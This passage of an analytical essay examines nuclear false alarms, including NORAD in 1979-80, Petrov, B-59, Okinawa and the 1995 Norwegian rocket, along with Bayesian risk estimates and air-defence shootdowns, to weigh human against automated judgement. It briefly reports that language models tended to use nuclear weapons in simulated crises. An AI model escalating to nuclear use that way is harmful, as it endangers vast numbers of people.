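On 9 November 1979, a simulation of a Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test software got into the live warning system and appeared at several command posts at once. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) says that the test software had somehow transferred its data to the regular display. It calls the usual story, that a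 technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

Sensor data revealed the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, radar sites reported to the warning centre that they had detected no missiles. After six minutes, the satellites had not confirmed an attack either. Officers had also been sceptical from the start because tension between the superpowers was low.

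This weakens Lin's claim that an AI would almost certainly have reported a real attack. The claim could be true of an AI that received its data from NORAD's central computer, where the simulation was running. An AI connected directly to the radars and satellites could have noticed that they had detected nothing. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million.

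A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check its communication lines. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in a device that prepared these messages, and when it failed, 2s began to replace some of the zeros at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and then 200. Within two minutes, the command had sent bomber crews to start their aircraft engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's account to Carter.

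Hart and Goldwater found that officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts' displays showed different numbers. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they received their data by another route. But NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out, so its staff could not see the error that had alarmed staff at the other command posts.

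The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat. Some of the apparent escalation that night was therefore the result of routine procedure.

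Engineers added software to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false numbers came back, and the new software failed to stop them. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, changed the format of the test message and installed a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

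### How close were these alarms to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the June 1980 alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. But GAO (1985) later told Congress that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Lewis and colleagues include the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980 in their list of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used.

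The senators have the better case on the June alarms. No bomber moved, officers recognised the error within minutes, and nobody asked the president for a decision. Starting engines was a precaution that crews often practised, and it did not commit them to further action. The senators relied heavily on briefings from the commands they were investigating, but Brown's confidential account to Carter agrees with theirs on these points.

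A precaution can still alarm the other side. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official could not promise that this wouldn't happen.

Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that came just after a burst of false data. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing someone to ignore a real one.

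### How far an alarm should change the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the correct way to combine an alarm with what was known before it. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year. The chance of a false alarm on any one day is then 1 in 365. An alarm therefore multiplies that day's odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ (1/365), or about 347.

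| Situation | Daily chance of attack before the alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 10 million | 1 | About 0.0035% |
| War, if false alarms stay as rare as in peace | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 26% |
| War, if false alarms become ten times as frequent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 3.4% |

In peacetime an alarm is almost certainly false, even though the system is accurate by most standards, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. In the last row, an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by only about 35. A system that still used the peacetime rate of false alarms would report a 26 percent chance of attack when the correct figure was 3.4 percent.

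At one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day war is 1 − (1 − 1/365)³⁰, or about 8 percent. At ten a year, it is about 57 percent. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 on each day of the war, the chance over the same 30 days is about 3 percent, so a false alarm is more likely than a real attack at either rate.

One serious false alarm a year is close to the published average for threat assessment conferences, although that count is incomplete and includes a real launch. The tenfold increase is a guess. False alarms could become more frequent in war even if the sensors worked as well as ever, because there would be more missiles and aircraft to sort through. Flying accidents in the Second World War similarly rose mainly because pilots flew more. Jamming and damage could cause further false alarms.

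Either a machine or a person can make the error in this example, which is to use the wrong rate. Engineers can correct the rate in a computer only if they know the new one, and nobody has measured the rate of false alarms during a war between nuclear powers. People often ignore the base rate. In 1978 researchers told 60 doctors and students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2 percent, but only 11 of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95 percent. A warning officer who knew that war had broken out could make the same mistake by accounting for the greater danger of attack but not for the extra false alarms.

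How much an alarm should raise the estimated odds of an attack also depends on its details. The random numbers of June 1980 were far more likely to come from a fault than from an attack, so that alarm should have raised the odds much less than an average one. The realistic simulation of 1979 should have raised them more, until the sensor sites reported seeing nothing.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real, but the right response also depends on whether it can be reversed. A 3.4 percent chance of nuclear attack is a strong reason to send bomber crews to their aircraft, since they can leave again later. Launching missiles at that probability would be a terrible decision, because nobody can recall them and 96.6 percent of such alarms would be false.

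### Why two kinds of sensor help

Satellites and radars detect different physical signs of an attack, so a hot spot on the ground that sets off a false satellite warning should not also produce a radar track.

Suppose the wartime alarm with a 3.4 percent chance of being real came from satellites. Suppose also that radars detect 95 percent of attacks and would wrongly confirm one satellite false alarm in 100. If the radars also report missiles, the chance of an attack rises to about 77 percent. If they report nothing, it falls to about 0.2 percent. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because the radars had detected no missiles.

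The benefit of a second report depends on the two sensors' errors having different causes. If one satellite false alarm in ten came from a fault that also produced a false radar report, the radar report would raise the chance of attack to only about 23 percent, rather than the 77 percent someone would calculate by assuming the sensors were independent.

In 1980, the sensors were less independent than their number suggested. Satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed on the results. A fault inside NORAD could therefore affect the data the other three posts received from several sensors at once. The bomber over Thule could have caused a similar problem, since a single crash might have produced several apparent signs of a Soviet attack.

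The check was even weaker in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied command systems, found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that warnings from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a false reading from one type of sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

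The rule was partly reasonable, because a crisis does make an attack more likely. But intelligence about tension cannot replace radar. It describes the situation before the alarm, so it belongs in the prior odds, while a radar report provides new evidence about whether missiles are in the air. Tension can also make false alarms more frequent, which the rule did not account for.

### Two attempts to calculate the risk

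Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They combined NORAD's data on false alarms with a model of how long leaders would have to decide, and assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning. The estimate does not include the chance that a crisis happens or the chance that a leader would launch.

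The method depends on whether officers can explain a signal before time runs out. Barrett and colleagues reuse the earlier decision times and assume that the chance of a signal remaining unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y), where *y* is the average time needed to explain one. Their central value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. Under launch on warning, American leaders facing land-based missiles would have about 20 minutes, and 0.3 percent of signals would remain unexplained by then. Against missiles from nearby submarines, they would have about three and a quarter minutes, and 40 percent of signals would remain unexplained.

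Small changes in the assumptions therefore have very large effects. From 1977 to 1983, there were on average about 12 possible-threat conferences a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one unexplained signal in a month would be about 4 percent if every signal had seemed to be a land-based missile, and over 99 percent if every signal had seemed to come from a nearby submarine. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula is based on mathematical reasoning, not on data about how long such conferences lasted.

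Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model estimates the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. It treats false alarms as random events and multiplies their rate by the chance of passing each later step toward a launch. Most of the inputs are ranges, from which a computer draws 10,000 combinations of values. The main inputs are listed in the paper and in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

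| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crises | Most likely 0.02 a year, at most 0.06 | One to three events in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Possible-threat display conferences | 43 to 255 a year in each country | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year in each country | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Chance of launch if a false alarm reaches the leader in calm times | One in three on average | One case without a launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
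| Chance of launch if one reaches the leader in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

If leaders might launch even in calm times, the model's average estimate is 2 percent a year and its median is 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If they might launch only in a crisis, the average is 1 percent and the median is 0.3 percent.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than these totals. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would cut the median from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have more time. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time would roughly halve the median. Nuclear terrorism could be mistaken for an attack by the other country, but it adds little risk compared with ordinary false alarms.

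The chances of a launch in the table come from a formula for events that have never happened. After *n* opportunities without a launch, the formula sets the average chance at 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in two when there have been no opportunities. This is a standard way to express ignorance but a poor estimate of what leaders would do. If they would launch after one such alarm in 100, the crisis-only average would fall from 1 percent a year to 0.02 percent.

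The model also uses this formula to set the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference. When Barrett and colleagues reduced the assumed number of past false alarms, that chance went up, because fewer harmless alarms provide less evidence that alarms stay harmless. Halving the assumed number of false alarms therefore reduced the estimated risk by less than half.

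The historical record rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly chance of an inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting a yearly chance above about 8 percent. At a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of a war in that time would have been slightly more than half, so the absence of one is some evidence against the model but does not refute it.

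Other estimates are similar. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, put the chance that nuclear deterrence between the two countries fails at about 1 percent a year from all causes. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been over 50 percent, which also comes to about 1 percent a year. Both estimates cover more than false alarms, and Lundgren's includes wars that grow out of crises or conventional fighting. Barrett and colleagues present Hellman's figure as a check on their own, but they took their rate of crises from his work, so the two estimates are not independent.

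## What people did when nuclear warnings were wrong

Any estimate of the risk from false alarms depends on how often people would act on one, which nobody knows. The evidence is a handful of cases in which people held back. The argument for human judgement rests mostly on four of them: Stanislav Petrov's alarm in 1983, the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, a disputed launch order on Okinawa that same weekend, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The evidence for these four is uneven, and for Okinawa it is little more than one man's memory.

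### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was covering another officer's shift. The computer reported one American Minuteman missile, then four more, and gave the information its highest reliability rating. The alarm came at a bad time, only three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. According to Lewis and colleagues, the rules required Petrov to pass the report up at once, because Soviet leaders would have had only eight to ten minutes to order retaliation.

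Petrov later said he doubted the warning mainly because it showed so few missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that he had been trained to expect an all-out American attack and did not fully trust the satellites, which were fairly new. The satellites had also failed to detect any missile exhaust trails. Even so, he remembered being unable to move, as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan.

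Ground radar had detected nothing, as many retellings note, but that could not have helped Petrov much when he decided. Missiles from the middle of the United States take many minutes to rise into view of radars in the Soviet Union. Lewis and colleagues estimate that Petrov had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to know he was right. Until then, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later admitted that he had not been sure. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol. Petrov himself said the reprimand was for neglecting to fill in the log.

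His commanders, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, could still have stopped a launch. Lewis and colleagues accept that one of them might have reached the same conclusion. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a veteran of Soviet nuclear command, who described frequent false alarms. Senior officers may therefore have been used to doubting the satellites.

The sources for the alarm itself are good. General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and received Petrov's report, made the incident public in the 1990s. The only source for what Petrov was thinking is his own account, in interviews he gave years later.

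### Who stopped the torpedo on B-59

On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface with practice depth charges. The United States had told the Soviet government that these charges were a signal to surface, but nobody had told the submarine captains. The explosions damaged B-59's radio antennas, so the crew could not receive all the messages that might have told them whether war had begun.

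Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the boat was submerged and said he would "blast them now". Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, then persuaded him to wait for orders, perhaps with help from the political officer. According to Peace News, two other officers from B-59 also remembered Savitsky giving the order to ready the nuclear torpedo while submerged, then changing his mind.

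The National Security Archive (2022) places the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced in the dark to charge its batteries. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who captained another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that Savitsky took this for an attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

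Ketov was not aboard B-59, but Arkhipov was. Arkhipov is known to have spoken about the incident in public only once, at a conference in 1997. He said that the captain had been too shocked to understand what was happening and might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or beside it. He left out his own part and disliked the story, which he considered a smear on the Soviet navy. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 for their debriefing in Moscow does not mention the incident. The number of nuclear torpedoes is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues say each boat carried three, while the National Security Archive says each carried one.

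Several men support the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but accounts of how close he came to firing it, and how much Arkhipov did to stop him, rely on memory and hearsay.

Ketov is also the main source for the rules. He recalled that captains could use the weapon if depth charges ruptured the hull, if the submarine came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. On B-59 three senior officers had to agree. If that is right, Arkhipov broke no rule, because the procedure gave him a veto. A second officer could also push a captain towards firing. On a sister boat, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, largely for show, because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance.

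### The Okinawa story

In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the recollections of John Bordne, who had served in the US Air Force with nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles on Okinawa. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 the crews received a coded order to launch, and that the codes matched. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at Bordne's site, was suspicious because a launch order should have come only at the highest level of alert, which nobody had declared, and because some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. He held the launch and telephoned for clarification. When a lieutenant at another site wanted to go ahead, Bassett sent two airmen to shoot him if he tried to launch. An order to stand down then arrived.

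Bassett had died by the time the story appeared, and no public document confirms the order. A second veteran, who spoke to a Japanese journalist on condition of anonymity, gave an account that broadly matched. Other veterans of the missile units told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the events could not have happened as Bordne described them. If the story is true, it is the most alarming of the four, because the mistaken order passed authentication and there was no sensor to check it against. But it remains unproven, and an argument for human judgement should not depend on it.

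### The rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than their earlier rockets and climbed 930 miles. It looked very much like a submarine-launched Trident missile to Russian radar operators. Norway had given its neighbours a range of dates and the coordinates of the landing zone five weeks earlier, but the notice seems never to have reached the radar station.

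The radars worked properly and the officers followed procedure. Within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase and was on the phone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff. The danger passed because they had time to wait for more data. They followed the rocket's track for several minutes, until it was clear that it would come down outside Russia.

According to Lewis and colleagues, there was concern in 1995 that a single warhead, exploded at high altitude, could disable Russia's detection systems before a larger strike. The small number of missiles that reassured Petrov, five, could therefore have alarmed another officer. Petrov made a good guess about American plans, but it would have been wrong if the United States had planned to begin with a small strike.

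The evidence for this case is mixed. Norway's letter survives, and Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time, but much of the rest comes from later interviews with Russian officers. Nobody has shown that he seriously considered firing. He is also a poor example of sound human judgement, since Lewis and colleagues list his drinking among the risks of the period.

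### Three abilities

The men involved in these cases used at least three different abilities, though people who cite the cases usually credit "human judgement". A machine could acquire some of these abilities more easily than others.

In some of these cases, people knew facts that the system did not hold. Petrov knew what kind of attack Soviet planners expected, and Arkhipov, in Ketov's version, could see what the searchlights were for. Engineers can supply a machine with any fact they expect to matter. A rule that a first strike of five missiles is unlikely would take one line of code, and a computer that compared radar tracks with a list of announced launches would probably have done better in 1995 than the people who mislaid the letter announcing the launch. It is harder to account for facts that nobody expected to matter, because, as Messmer notes, there is little data from nuclear crises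 to train a system on.

Petrov distrusted the satellites because they were new. Engineers can program a machine to account for how often its sensors fail and to lower its confidence when two of them disagree, but it is much harder to program it to detect a flaw in its own design. The Soviet computer gave its top rating to a false report caused by reflected sunlight, presumably because the reflection passed every test its designers had thought of. A second system from different designers might have caught the mistake. A person can more easily catch such a mistake if they know how the machine reached its answer. Messmer contrasts systems that follow written rules, which give consistent and repeatable answers, with neural networks, whose reasoning is difficult to reconstruct. An officer supervising a neural network might distrust it in general without knowing which part of its answer to question.

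The last ability is being unwilling to start a nuclear war. Designers can imitate this by setting a threshold. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *B* is the harm that launching would prevent in a real attack, and *C* is the harm of launching at a false alarm, then launching makes sense only if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the machine should launch only when it calculates that the probability of an attack is above 99 percent. Panic and ambition would not affect its decision. But somebody has to choose the 99 in advance, which is a moral decision, and the rule fails if the machine assigns a high probability to an attack that isn't happening, as the Soviet computer did. A simpler way to prevent a machine from launching the weapons is to leave it disconnected from them.

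A person who is reluctant to use nuclear weapons can refuse to fire even while believing that the attack is real. Whether that is desirable depends on what retaliation would achieve once deterrence has failed. Some evidence suggests that current AI models lack a similar reluctance. Language models have tended to use nuclear weapons against each other in abstract simulated crises, although RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* cautions that these results give little insight into how real crises escalate.

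### Objections and replies

People caused much of the danger that other people then removed. On B-59 the danger came from a frightened captain. American crews had provoked him, and his superiors had not kept him informed. In 1995 somebody failed to pass on a letter. Of the three well-attested cases, only Petrov's began with a machine error. An electronic lock that needed a code from Moscow would have made B-59 safer without relying on anyone's good judgement, but it would also have made the torpedo unusable if Moscow had been destroyed.

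Petrov's importance is also easy to exaggerate, because nobody can say how large a risk he removed. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack, according to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet. The evidence does not support that much confidence. His superiors would also have had reasons to doubt the warning, since they would have known that the satellites were new and had reported only five missiles. But they would have had less time than Petrov, and an officer would have told them the attack was real.

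Petrov's decision doesn't reveal much about what another officer would have done. He thought that his engineering background had helped him, and that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty. Luck also mattered on B-59, at least in Ketov's version, in which equipment on the stairway delayed the captain long enough for Arkhipov to reach him.

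Lewis and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from such cases. In their view, individual decisions, often against protocol, have prevented disaster on several occasions. They call the quality behind these decisions "prudent judgment", a practical wisdom that takes account of what one does not know, and distinguish it from both trained judgement and gut feeling. In another of their examples, from November 1962, the British intelligence officer Gervase Cowell received the signal that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, was supposed to send if a Soviet attack was imminent. Cowell correctly judged it a fraud, as Penkovsky was already under arrest.

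They do not treat this quality as a dependable safeguard. They ask how long it can last and whether it exists in every nuclear state, and they recommend giving leaders more time and involving more people in the decision. The cases support that advice better than they support the phrase "often against protocol". Petrov appears to have broken the rules, and Bassett may have too if the Okinawa story is true, but Arkhipov used a veto that the rules gave him, and the Russians in 1995 followed their procedures.

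Orlando goes further in "Salvific User Error", an article in *Survival* 68.2 (April-May 2026), the journal of the London research institute IISS. As RTVI summarises it, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider, and that people provide all three. He thinks operators' doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects. Orlando would use AI to analyse data and intelligence but would never let it decide on a launch. He mainly argues against the AI "dead hand", a system that would retaliate even if an attack had killed a country's leaders or cut them off. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own.

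Orlando also expects that some nuclear powers may automate launch decisions anyway, and he thinks an enemy who suspects this will be less likely to attack. This concession weakens his case. It implies that human hesitation undermines deterrence, because the reluctance that stops a mistaken launch also makes retaliation for a real attack less certain.

A more basic problem is that he defends departures from procedure by citing the ones that turned out well. The Iranian operator who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 also departed from procedure by firing without approval, as did the Soviet generals who had an American U-2 shot down over Cuba on the day of the B-59 incident. These examples don't count against a narrower rule that people may withhold fire when they have doubts but may not open fire without approval, however certain they feel.

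### What the cases can and cannot establish

The cases show that a trained person who is frightened and short of time can still have good reasons to reject a false warning issued with high confidence. To do so, the person needs a source of information separate from the warning and a few minutes to use it. One well-documented example is enough to establish both points.

Survivor bias makes it hard to estimate how often people succeed in stopping false alarms. The cases available for study are the ones that ended well, and an alarm is counted as a close call largely because somebody is thought to have stopped it. If an officer had failed and a nuclear war had followed, there might be few historians left to record it. Alarms that somebody dismissed in seconds mostly go unrecorded too, so the total number of chances to fail is unknown.

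Even at face value, the record is too short to show that people reliably stop mistaken launches. At 95 percent confidence, the three well-attested cases rule out only success rates below about 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that each case would have led to a launch if the person had not intervened, which nobody has shown.

More cases of the same kind would not solve the problem. Every warning on record was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the screen would have been right every time.

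## Automated air defences and the people who supervise them

Air-defence crews cannot dismiss every alarm as false, because many of the missiles and aircraft they detect really are attacking. They decide within minutes, sometimes within one minute, and rely on software to track and classify what the radar detects. Their record is therefore the closest wartime evidence on how people and machines would handle a nuclear warning together. Like the collections of friendly-fire incidents, it is better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen.

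### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps to classify them and matches targets with weapons. An Iranian airliner bound for Dubai took off and climbed towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

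According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), the official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis had also identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification, but the finding about altitude doesn't establish this stronger claim. An operator had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, which seemed to confirm that the approaching aircraft was an F-14.

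The Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore or misread whatever doesn't fit the attack they expect. The *Ark Royal*'s aircrews attacked the *Sheffield* for the same reason. Later researchers put more weight on overload and awkward displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, or how fast. During a battle, an operator had to work this out by comparing readings taken at different times, in his head, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Someone may also have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude.

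A third explanation is that Aegis changed the number it used to track the airliner. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had labelled it 4131. Captain Kristen Dotterway's reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically adopted 4131 for the airliner and matched 4474 with an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the American aircraft. This would explain why several people reported a descent, though it remains a reconstruction.

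About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. In that time, the crew could have checked the altitude twice under the right track number and seen that the aircraft was climbing. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but his ship was not exchanging fire with speedboats, as the *Vincennes* was.

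### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries defend against both aircraft and missiles, and their software can classify a target and engage it automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer misclassified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

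The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited, but they thought a missile was heading for their own radar, and waiting would have seemed likely to get them killed.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's equipment without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding explains that this time several radars close together had been following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

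The people in that last case were on the loop and did not realise how little time they had to intervene. They thought getting ready was a reversible step, like starting a bomber's engines, but with the system in automatic mode it was a decision to fire.

Ding counts these three incidents as 25 percent of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, but in one of them the Patriot battery was the victim. Its missiles hit friendly aircraft in the other two. That is still a lot, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If only one friendly flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A misclassification rate that seems negligible in a laboratory can therefore be far too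 high when almost all the aircraft in the sky are friendly.

The panel recommended giving operators more control over the battery. Ding doubts this would have helped much, because the operators had little time or information to use in overruling the computer. Petrov, by comparison, had several minutes and a reason of his own to distrust the satellites. The Patriot crews would have needed something similar, such as a working link to a unit that knew where friendly aircraft were.

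### The *Gettysburg*

The cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The ship's equipment had not clearly identified the jet for the crew as either friendly or hostile. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarized it in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew recognised friendly aircraft mainly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both systems had been failing for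 weeks, and Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening.

Marine Corps Times reconstructed the night from the 152-page report. American aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered sooner than expected with drones and missiles. Some returning jets got new orders to help defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. People on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The watch also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

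The F/A-18s therefore appeared as unknown contacts, and the cruiser's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. They fired two missiles within about a minute. The two men in the first jet watched one turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet had their hands near the ejection handle when the other missile burned out and passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The cruiser was also tracking a third jet but did not fire at it.

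Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. Nobody had told the operators about the IFF fault, so they treated an unanswered challenge as stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles. An unanswered challenge then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by 100. If a faulty IFF gets a reply from only half of friendly aircraft, an unanswered challenge only doubles those odds.

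Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and an officer on the carrier's staff noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was, but almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so most of that delay mattered only for the third jet. Still, the investigators held that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, and they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

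They also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This finding fits poorly with a Navy officer's statement to reporters that the IFF problem came from software used across the fleet. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

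Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a more specific claim in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025, before the report came out. He wrote that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet, and that another had recognised it by its radar emissions. The second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer because of a fault that nobody had told the crew about. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and the Navy redacted much of its report, so these details are unconfirmed. If they are right, a spoken warning might have saved the aircraft.

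### Decisions made before the ship sailed

The Navy's investigators attributed the *Vincennes* shootdown mainly to human error, while the Patriot's misclassifications look like machine errors. Ding argues that both descriptions leave out the years in which contractors designed the software and officials bought it.

The American armed forces have usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials and contractors write down the requirements and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system, in that order. The people who will operate it can examine it properly only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The armed forces then field a system with confusing displays, weaknesses that an experienced user would have spotted, or faults that testers reported and nobody fixed. According to one study of military aviation mishaps, which Ding cites,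 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the earliest stage of design.

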